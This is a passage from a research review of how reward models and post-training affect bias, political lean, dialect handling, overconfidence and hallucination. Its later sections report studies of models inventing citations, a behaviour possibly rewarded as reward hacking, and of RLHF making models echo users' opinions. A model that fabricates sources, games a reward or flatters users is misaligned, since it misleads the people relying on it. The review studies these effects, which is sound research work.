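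To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap was smaller with more data, and Gemma and Llama came close together at about 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

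A reward model's lean therefore does not have to come from its raters. Two developers could use the same ratings and still get reward models with different values. Pretraining is thus a plausible source of the political lean in the truth-trained models, but Christian and colleagues did not measure political lean, and Fulay and colleagues used only the Pythia family. Training several model families on the same facts and then using them to score TwinViews would test this directly.

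### Survey answers and demographic groups

Researchers can also audit whose opinions a reward model scores highest. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option in the OpinionQA survey. Elle turned the scores into percentages by giving each option a share proportional to exp(score), then compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the same Wasserstein measure as Santurkar and colleagues.

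How closely a group's opinions matched a reward model's depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar across all seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education matched best, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worst. The better match with people with less formal education would be surprising if reward models simply reproduced their raters' opinions and most raters, like InstructGPT's, had university degrees.

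The method could have produced part of this ranking. A reward model that scores all four options nearly equally gives each about 25%. A group split evenly across the options would then score a perfect 1, while a group united behind the first option would score 0.5, whatever either group believes. If several of the seven reward models had such flat scores, they would all rank divided groups above united ones. Comparing average positions as well would help check this.

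Elle also tried telling reward models whose views to represent, which would be cheaper than recruiting more varied raters. Three kinds of prompt described a group or asked for answers as one of its members. Most of the seven reward models matched the group better without these prompts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

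Developers often choose a reward model by its result on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines whether choosing models this way also favors less biased ones. It tests 27 models, including some language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities define a reward as described above.

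One test has reward models score a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, the stereotypical continuation calls him a probable terrorist and the anti-stereotypical one calls him a pacifist. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, scored the stereotypical continuation higher in 64% of gender pairs and 58% of occupation pairs, but in only 43% of race pairs and 40% of religion pairs. These tendencies cancelled out in the total, so its overall figure of 51% looks neutral. Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

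Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were better at recognizing safe and moral answers (a rank correlation of 0.80 across 24 models). They were also better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, not significant). The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family, so the underlying language model predicted stereotyping better than the benchmark did. This fits the results on agency and communion, though models in the same family also tend to share preference data and release dates.

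Two tests of the same bias can give different results. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference for either gender when researchers changed only the pronouns in sentences about people at work. But in a test where models scored possible continuations of a text, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied closely. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes so strongly that it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly told it to continue the text.

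### The same answer for different people

Some differences in score do not affect training, including part of the preference that Demir and colleagues found for prompts describing a white or male person. To measure that preference, they used only the paired prompts where race or gender should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a small language model and discarded any with words for race or gender that would need changing to fit the other version of the prompt. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family then scored each remaining answer under both versions.

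Answers written for the white version of the prompt scored 0.33 higher under that version than under the Black one, and answers written for the Black version scored 0.15 higher under the white one. The average of the two differences, 0.24, is a constant preference for the white version. Half the gap between them, 0.09, is the bonus an answer gets under the version it was written for. For gender, the constant preference was also about 0.24 and the bonus about 0.15.

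The constant preference has no effect under GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt. If every answer to the white version gets an extra 0.24 points, none gains an advantage. The bonus does create an advantage, because it raises answers tailored to the white or Black version above other answers to that version. Training can therefore teach the model to answer the two people differently. If two answers were equally common before training and differed in reward only by the 0.09 bonus, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 would produce the tailored one about 71% of the time.

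### Dialect

The same distinction helps reconcile two audits of how reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to rewrite 1,843 RewardBench items in this dialect. The 17 reward models they tested picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average after the rewriting, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's phone. The reward model favoured a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but an answer that gave a PIN when the text was rewritten.

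Mire and colleagues then kept the prompt in African American Language and varied only the dialect of the answer. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream English version higher. Training on such scores would push a model to reply in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in, although some speakers may want that. The researchers suggest that the drop in accuracy is partly due to how little African American Language appears in preference data.

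Students who speak African American Language had rated texts rewritten with one of the two sets of rules at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect odd writing. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or transcribed, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Those pairs had no prompts and came largely from social media, so they are less like chatbot answers.

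Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard English and African American Language. The preferences were small and changed direction with the task. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American Language. Two reward models from one developer, one built on a base Llama and the other on its instruction-tuned version, favored opposite dialects.

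These results are evidence against a uniform penalty for the dialect, but they are less informative about training. The answer to each problem stayed the same while the dialect of the prompt changed, so the differences in reward may be mostly constant across answers to the same prompt, and GRPO cancels out such differences. The test that kept the prompt fixed is more relevant to how an assistant will write, and is worth repeating on newer reward models with answers written by speakers of the dialect.

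### Confident wording

The audits most relevant to hallucination concern confidence, because a reward for sounding sure applies to false answers as well as true ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The two models in their main test, a reward model and a language model trained with DPO, consistently favoured the confident copy, whether the benchmark marked the answer as better or worse.

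Preference datasets rarely contain such numbers, according to Leng and colleagues, so raters can hardly have taught this preference directly. The reward model may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedging, or inherited an association between confidence and quality from the underlying language model. Reward scores in *Relying on the Unreliable* suggest that reward models penalize doubt more than they reward emphasis. Plain answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Raters' choices in the same work followed the same pattern.

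Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to score high confidence above low on preferred answers, and low above high on rejected ones. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training Llama 3 8B with the corrected reward model lowered the expected calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Training with the same requests for confidence scores but the original reward model produced a less well-calibrated model, so the correction itself helped.

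This is good evidence that a flaw in the reward model contributes to overconfidence, at least when a model states its confidence as a number. But the correction treats preferred answers as correct, so it depends on the quality of the feedback. If raters preferred the charming answer that places Fleming's discovery in Oxford, the corrected reward model would learn to favour high confidence in that answer.

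### From scores to behaviour

Most of these researchers did not train a language model on the rewards they audited, and the scores alone can't predict the result of training, which also depends on what the starting model tends to write. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that audit results alone also can't predict whether correcting a bias in the reward model will help. It constructs four cases that share the same reward model, the same corrected version and the same audit results. Only the starting language model differs, yet training on the corrected reward improves the outcome in some cases and worsens it in others.

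A developer might remove a reward for confident wording from a reward model that also favours long answers. If the language model's answers vary greatly in length, training may then favour length more strongly, and the extra sentences may add false claims. If its answers are all about the same length, the correction could work as intended. An audit that scores a fixed set of texts would give the same result in both cases.

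After their audit, Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no race or gender, to limit any initial bias, and then trained it on the reward model with GRPO. To test whether the model had begun to tailor its answers, they compared the scores of each group's own answers with those of answers adapted from the other group. The two sets scored almost equally before GRPO. Afterwards, each group's own answers scored higher, as expected from the small bonus for tailored answers.

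## Hallucination before and after post-training

Testing a base model and the assistant built from it on the same questions is the most direct way to see how post-training affects hallucination. The assistant may give more false answers, abstain less often, or make much the same errors with more confidence. Papers often call all three hallucination, although they cause different kinds of harm.

Suppose a base model gets 50 of 100 hard questions wrong and gives most of its wrong answers a probability of about 40%. If the tuned model makes the same 50 errors but gives them a probability of 97%, it has learned no new falsehoods, but software that sends doubtful answers to a person for checking will no longer flag them. If it makes 60 errors, it has lost knowledge or picked up mistakes. An assistant that used to decline 30 of the questions and now guesses at them will give more false answers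 and probably more true ones, as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1.

### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues found invented information about half as often in InstructGPT's outputs as in GPT-3's, which suggests that post-training reduced hallucination. But their tasks tested whether a model keeps to a text in the prompt, and learning to follow instructions could explain much of the improvement. The result is little evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory.

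A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 documented that RLHF made the model's calibration worse, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. This is compatible with the earlier improvement, because a model can keep closer to a supplied text and still be too sure of its wrong answers.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tracked four small base models (1.4 to 7 billion parameters) through post-training on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model went through SFT on the answers raters preferred, then either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicted raters' choices 69% of the time. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of 1,152 statements expressing prejudiced stereotypes before training and more than 80% afterwards,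 whereas Ouyang and colleagues had found no significant change on their two stereotype tests. SFT contributed most to both changes.

The stereotype result may reflect a tendency to say "yes". The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with each stereotyped statement and counted the "yes" answers. In an ethics test, they described 983 morally wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality. The share of mistaken "no" answers fell from 57% to about 39%. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would seem more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data taught the models to agree with users. Adding statements that contradict the stereotypes would show whether the models had come to favour the stereotypes or would agree with anything.

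### More confidence in wrong answers

Later studies measured confidence directly. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the successive pieces of its answer, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

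| Model | Near-certain errors, base → tuned | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 4% → 23% |

The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, is a fairer measure than the increase because the tuned models also gave more near-certain correct answers, 1.7 to 3.6 times as many as the base models. Of the answers given with at least 95% confidence, the base models got 3% or 4% wrong, about as many as that confidence implied, while the tuned models got 11% to 26% wrong.

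Two people checked 500 of these errors by hand and confirmed 493 as false. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the same question, 68% of the near-certain errors kept coming back unchanged. Agreement between samples was a useful sign of correctness in the base models, but it was barely better than chance in the tuned ones. A check that runs the question twice and abstains when the answers differ, like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, would therefore miss many of these errors.

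The study's figures are inconsistent, however. For Qwen3-8B, the main results give 50 near-certain errors before tuning and 1,768 after, but a later test gives 92 and 924, so the increase is either 35-fold or 10-fold. The accuracy figures conflict more seriously, because accuracy falls by 8 to 11 percentage points after tuning in the main results but rises by 9 to 15 points for four of the same five models in a breakdown by dataset. The study is therefore good evidence that confidence in errors rose, but it doesn't establish whether the number of errors did. It also provides little evidence about abstention, because the models were prompted to give only the name.

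### How much the chat format contributes

Users talk to an assistant through a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template itself might make a model sound sure, so Huang and colleagues ran three tuned models with and without it and again counted errors made with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
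|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Huang and colleagues conclude that changes inside the model explain most of the increase. Their counts don't support this for every model, since removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama.

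The test changed other parts of the prompt as well as the template. The base models received an instruction to answer concisely and two worked examples, while the tuned models without the template received only the question. These results therefore don't show how the tuned models would have done with the same examples.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds a much smaller role for the template. Across six model pairs, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The template added another 2.7 points of calibration error, about a sixth of the total increase. Different measures may explain much of the disagreement. A wrong answer whose confidence rises from 94% to 96% starts to count as a near-certain error but hardly changes the calibration error, so counting errors above a fixed threshold exaggerates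 small shifts.

Part of the effect of conversation may come from whether an answer is attributed to the model or to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Calibration also got worse after post-training in two other comparisons. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that tuned models from three families were less well calibrated than their base versions on TriviaQA, and that every post-training method used for Olmo 2, an open model, worsened calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 2 with the chat version that Meta trained with RLHF. The base model was well calibrated on each wording of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

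### Which stage adds the confidence

Some open projects release a copy of the model after each stage of training. Huang and colleagues tested two such series, Zephyr and Tülu 3, on all 22,267 questions. Zephyr was built on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, and Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1.

| Stage | Near-certain errors, Zephyr | Near-certain errors, Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 186 | 63 |
| After SFT | 13 | 258 |
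| After DPO | 655 | 621 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | (no such stage) | 852 |

The drop to 13 occurred because Zephyr answered in full sentences after SFT. A sentence can be worded in many equally good ways, so its average probability rarely reaches 95%. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. Tülu 3's answers stayed about three tokens (words or parts of words) long throughout, so its figures are easier to compare. Near-certain answers, both correct and wrong, became more common at each stage, and the share that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and then 13%.

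Huang and colleagues attribute the effect of DPO to its objective, which always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. A model that doesn't know the relevant fact can still widen the gap by becoming more certain. In theory, the gap should stop growing when it matches the split among raters. But a dataset with only one verdict per pair doesn't record that split, so it gives the algorithm no stopping point.

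Their remedy puts a ceiling on the gap:

loss = −log σ(min(β × gap, ceiling)), with ceiling = 3.8 × exp(−u)

Here σ is the function that turns a reward gap into a probability of being preferred, and u measures the starting model's uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1 (every next word equally likely). Once the gap reaches the ceiling, the pair has no further effect on training. A ceiling of 3.8 corresponds to a preference of about 98%, and the lowest possible ceiling, 1.4, to about 80%. In effect, the ceiling prevents one verdict from being treated as evidence that nearly everyone would agree with it, especially when the starting model is unsure.

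The researchers tested this by giving the tuned Mistral-7B further preference training, with repeated passes over the same data.

| Passes over the data | Near-certain errors, ordinary DPO | Near-certain errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

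The reduction was only 2% after one pass and was largest, at 35%, after eight passes, in what Huang and colleagues call a stress test. The ceiling mainly prevents damage from overtraining, and 1,480 near-certain errors is still many times the base model's count. One would expect this if much of the overconfidence existed before this training began.

### When a program checks the answers

Confidence also rises when no rater or reward model is involved. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The models were already overconfident, with calibration errors above 30 points, and training made them more so.

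*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that as GRPO training raised accuracy, it also made a model's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. General overconfidence need not have this effect, because a model could become more confident about everything and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A user could then compensate by trusting only the most confident answers, but this is less reliable after GRPO because the remaining wrong answers are harder to identify.

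Training of this kind usually produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six of these models, including DeepSeek-R1, with six ordinary assistants, including DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks. In a sample of 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, most of R1's errors came from a false step in the reasoning.

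These results are only loosely about reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, which is SFT. The ordinary assistants had already been through post-training, so they were not base models. On one of the benchmarks, HaluEval, the models only had to choose which of two given answers was correct, so its "hallucination rate" measures how often they misjudge text they did not write.

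Li and Ng suggest three causes, all of which follow from rewarding only the final answer. If right answers are rare, the updates are erratic. The model must also vary its output to find right answers, which produces more false statements. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't correct the error. The second cause fits poorly with Huang and colleagues' finding that the variety of possible first words shrank during Tülu 3's reinforcement learning. In Li and Ng's experiments, a reward that also checked each sentence of reasoning against evidence reduced hallucination and improved results in mathematics, which supports their broader point that rewarding only the final answer leaves out too much.

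Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a more specific way that post-training can teach a model false statements. GRPO raises the probability of a whole response, including any false statements in it, if the final answer is right. In their illustration, a model asked to name a mountain writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward also reinforces the sentence about Arizona.

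To measure the effect, they trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements from responses that ended in a correct answer. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and gave it to copies of the model saved at different points in training. After the update that rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.2 points for false statements about questions not used in training, so a general rise in confidence can't explain the result.

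Taking a statement back made almost no difference to how well the models remembered it. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because GRPO gives a larger boost to a correct answer when few others in the group are correct. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect only from 5.7 to 5.1 points, but the penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After training had rewarded a false statement, the models chose this option 7.2 points less often, so they were less likely to reject the falsehood, at least when it appeared in a list. Choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and the researchers don't claim that users would see these falsehoods more often. Accuracy on new questions improved during the same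 training, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

### Invented references

A model that abstains less often can look less honest, and citations make this easier to see. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether post-training teaches models to invent sources. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An invented reference makes an answer look well supported to a rater who doesn't check it, so the rater's approval could reward the invention.

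Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before running any model. The test had 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions have well-known sources, a third have obscure ones, and a third have none. Twelve models answered every question under four prompts. They came from three series (Tülu 3 in two sizes and Olmo 2), each with a base model and three later stages. Naboulsi then checked the 40,840 citations using databases and a language model with web search.

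For questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. With three more models included, the share rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Most of the increase appeared after SFT, and the last stage, after DPO, did not increase the share further.

Much of this rise comes from the models citing more often. Only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% of the final versions' answers. An answer without citations counted as honest, which lowered the base models' rate. Naboulsi describes that low rate as a floor that comes partly from failing to do what the prompt asked.

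Asking for at least two citations raised the share of tuned models' answers that contained an invented citation from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In the three original base models, the request for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, because they mostly stopped citing. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the share rose from 48% to 72%, as it had in the tuned models, and Naboulsi could not identify why. With a prompt stating that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, only 32% of all answers contained a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

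One of the registered predictions failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent sources because training rewards the appearance of support, the increase should be steepest where a real source exists but is hard to recall. With twelve models, the increase there was not significantly steeper than for well-known sources, but this was weak evidence because the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly less steep than for well-known sources.

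Another experiment showed how a judge that does not check whether sources exist could encourage the behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple model to judge answers by the number and look of their citations. It rated the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations, so it was rewarding quantity. Human raters might also reward citations without checking them, since even the specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* overlooked invented ones.

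Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary obedience could produce the same results, since a model that has learned to do what users ask will invent sources when asked for ones it can't recall, even if it was never rewarded for a fake. The percentages are rough. In a sample chosen to include many fakes, the checking system flagged 78% of the fakes identified by Naboulsi, the only human labeller, and 22% of the citations it flagged were real. Differences between training stages are more reliable, because the system's errors did not vary detectably from one stage to another.

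### Why these comparisons cannot isolate human feedback

Testing after each stage narrows the search for a cause, but most of the feedback in these series did not come from people. A language model rated the responses in Zephyr's preference data, a collection called UltraFeedback, and most of those in Tülu 3's. Programs supplied the rewards in the mathematics training, and Atmakuru and Goyal used questions with known answers. Overconfidence and invented citations can therefore arise without human raters. Human raters' preference for answers that sound sure could still add to a problem that other parts of training also cause.

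Li and colleagues used human preferences throughout, but most of the damage they found came from SFT, where the models only imitated the preferred answers. Language models had written those answers. The raters may have picked the wrong ones, or imitating any answers of that kind may have had the same effect. Repeating the SFT with answers picked at random from each pair would help distinguish between these explanations.

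Preference training is just as hard to interpret because it introduces new prompts, new answers, a new objective and more updates at once. If Huang and colleagues are right that DPO makes a model more certain whenever it can still widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, some of the added confidence should appear even when the preferred answer is picked at random. Comparing a model trained on these random labels with one trained on the real labels would show how much the content of the feedback matters. Naboulsi similarly concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether the reward causes fabricated citations.

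## Demographic and viewpoint bias before and after post-training

In 2022 and 2023, the first comparisons of base and tuned models suggested that human feedback was giving chatbots left-leaning opinions. Later studies found that base models already had part of that lean, and that other biases grew even when the preference stage used no human raters.

### Early evidence of a left lean

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues gave the OpinionQA survey to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models best matched Americans with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The table compares one OpenAI base model with the newest tuned model on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

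| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched all of these groups less well than the base model did. It ended up closer to liberals because it moved away from them less. A loss of variety probably explains much of the drop, since text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, and no large group of people is that united. Its answers did match the most common answers of liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, although its scores shifted in the same direction, by about half as much as OpenAI's.

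OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of groups that resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but caution that OpenAI has not said who rated its commercial models. Almost none of the InstructGPT raters were over 65, and the tuned models matched that age group poorly, but so did the base models, which were trained without raters.

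Perez, Ringer and colleagues had already studied models' stated opinions in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), with questions written by language models. According to a summary in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), they found that RLHF made models express stronger political views and echo users' opinions. If a model echoes its users, the opinions it states depend partly on who is asking, and a survey that gives the model no information about the user will miss this.

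Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. On most questionnaires, most of the chatbots scored left of centre, whichever company had made them, though on one, most scored as centrists. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series scored near the centre, which suggests that the lean comes from post-training, but Rozado called this result inconclusive. Random answers also score near the centre, and 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. The program that matched responses to answer options also agreed with Rozado's own reading on only 56% of a sample from the base models, compared with 93% for the chatbots.

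Rozado also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages from right-leaning publications, books and machine-written answers, and the model's scores moved to the right. Fine-tuning on a left-leaning set moved them to the left. SFT alone can therefore create a political lean, though these results don't show that SFT created the lean in commercial chatbots.

### Signs of the lean in base models

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), every base model scored as less biased than the least biased chatbot, but the base models still averaged slightly left of centre. Incoherent text may have made their lean look weaker than it was. Meaningless answers can also make bias look stronger. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of Olmo answered "no" all 1,222 times. Its bias score was 50.8, higher than the tuned version's 46.0,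 even though answering "no" to everything expresses no political preference.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, reduced this problem by collecting 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, including answers to reworded and reversed versions. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its SFT and DPO versions, for example towards a larger welfare state and against restrictive immigration policy. The base version's lean was weaker, and it was not statistically significant on two of the eight policy issues.

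Ceron and colleagues also had language models classify samples of the training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO data, so either pretraining or post-training could have contributed to the lean. The political positions in the data and those of the model had a correlation above 0.9 at each stage, but this doesn't identify the stage responsible, because all the datasets lean the same way. The SFT data would probably correlate even with the base model, which never saw it. The DPO ratio is especially hard to interpret, because the preferred and rejected answers in a left-leaning pair may not differ politically.

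The lean in the base model fits the earlier finding that reward models favoured left-leaning statements after training only on facts. Together, these results make it unlikely that raters are the only source of the lean, although Ceron and colleagues could follow every stage of training only for Olmo 3.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, doubts that tuned models lean left when they can answer freely. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political, to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model tended to take a side. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments for and against. Questionnaires that demand agreement or disagreement don't allow such answers, so Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be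 an artefact of the format.

This can't explain every result, because Bhatia and colleagues also found a shift on immigration in free text. But Tam's examples help explain why base models score near the centre. A base model that argues for the left on one question and the right on the next averages near zero, as does a tuned model that never takes sides.

### Seven pairs of models and their views of China

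If post-training shapes models' opinions, developers in different countries might shift their models in different directions. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, using the base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three are from Mistral, Meta and Google, and four are from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI.

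The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. They inserted every pairing of eight countries, swapped the names, and varied whether the aggressor came first. For each version, they asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second. The main analysis uses the 31 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the answer. The effects went in the same direction with a looser filter that kept 75 scenarios.

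The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China, averaged over scenarios and opponents. Zero means no preference, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. These are the scores of the Chinese models with English prompts:

| Developer and model | Base | Tuned | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
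| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. So six of the seven models shifted in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's region. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Its preference for China was strongest in comparisons with Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) and weakest in comparisons with Indonesia (+0.78).

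Six out of seven is weak evidence of a general pattern. If both directions were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032, but it relies on two models with measurement problems. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that it may already have learned from instruction data. Mistral's base version gave the answers "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score compares two answers it would almost never produce. Repeating the t-test on the paper's figures gives p = 0.07 without GLM and p = 0.17 without GLM and Mistral.

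A Western model counts as shifting towards its developer's region if it moves against China, whether or not it favours its developer's own country. The tuned Mistral, a French model, disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven tuned models towards China, but the average shift was not significantly larger than in their base versions (p = 0.66).

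The near-zero scores of the base models are also hard to interpret. All except Mistral's gave almost all their probability to "A" and "B", so they had at least learned the format. But because the scores are averaged over both orders, a model that chose letters without understanding the dispute would also score about zero. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that the test doesn't reveal. Adding disputes where one country is plainly at fault would help, because a base model that can't tell who is at fault there can't show a national preference either.

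The size of Qwen's preference also depended on the format. When the tuned Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and across 60 answers it chose China about as often as the other country. Google's Gemma instead moved further against China when it reasoned first. The Qwen result is good evidence that post-training changed how one model answers forced-choice questions about China, but a user who asks for an explanation may see a much weaker preference.

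### Whether "the humans" are responsible

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper attributes the change to humans rather than data, but they compared released models and had no information about the raters. The change could have come from any part of post-training, including the SFT examples, which are also data.

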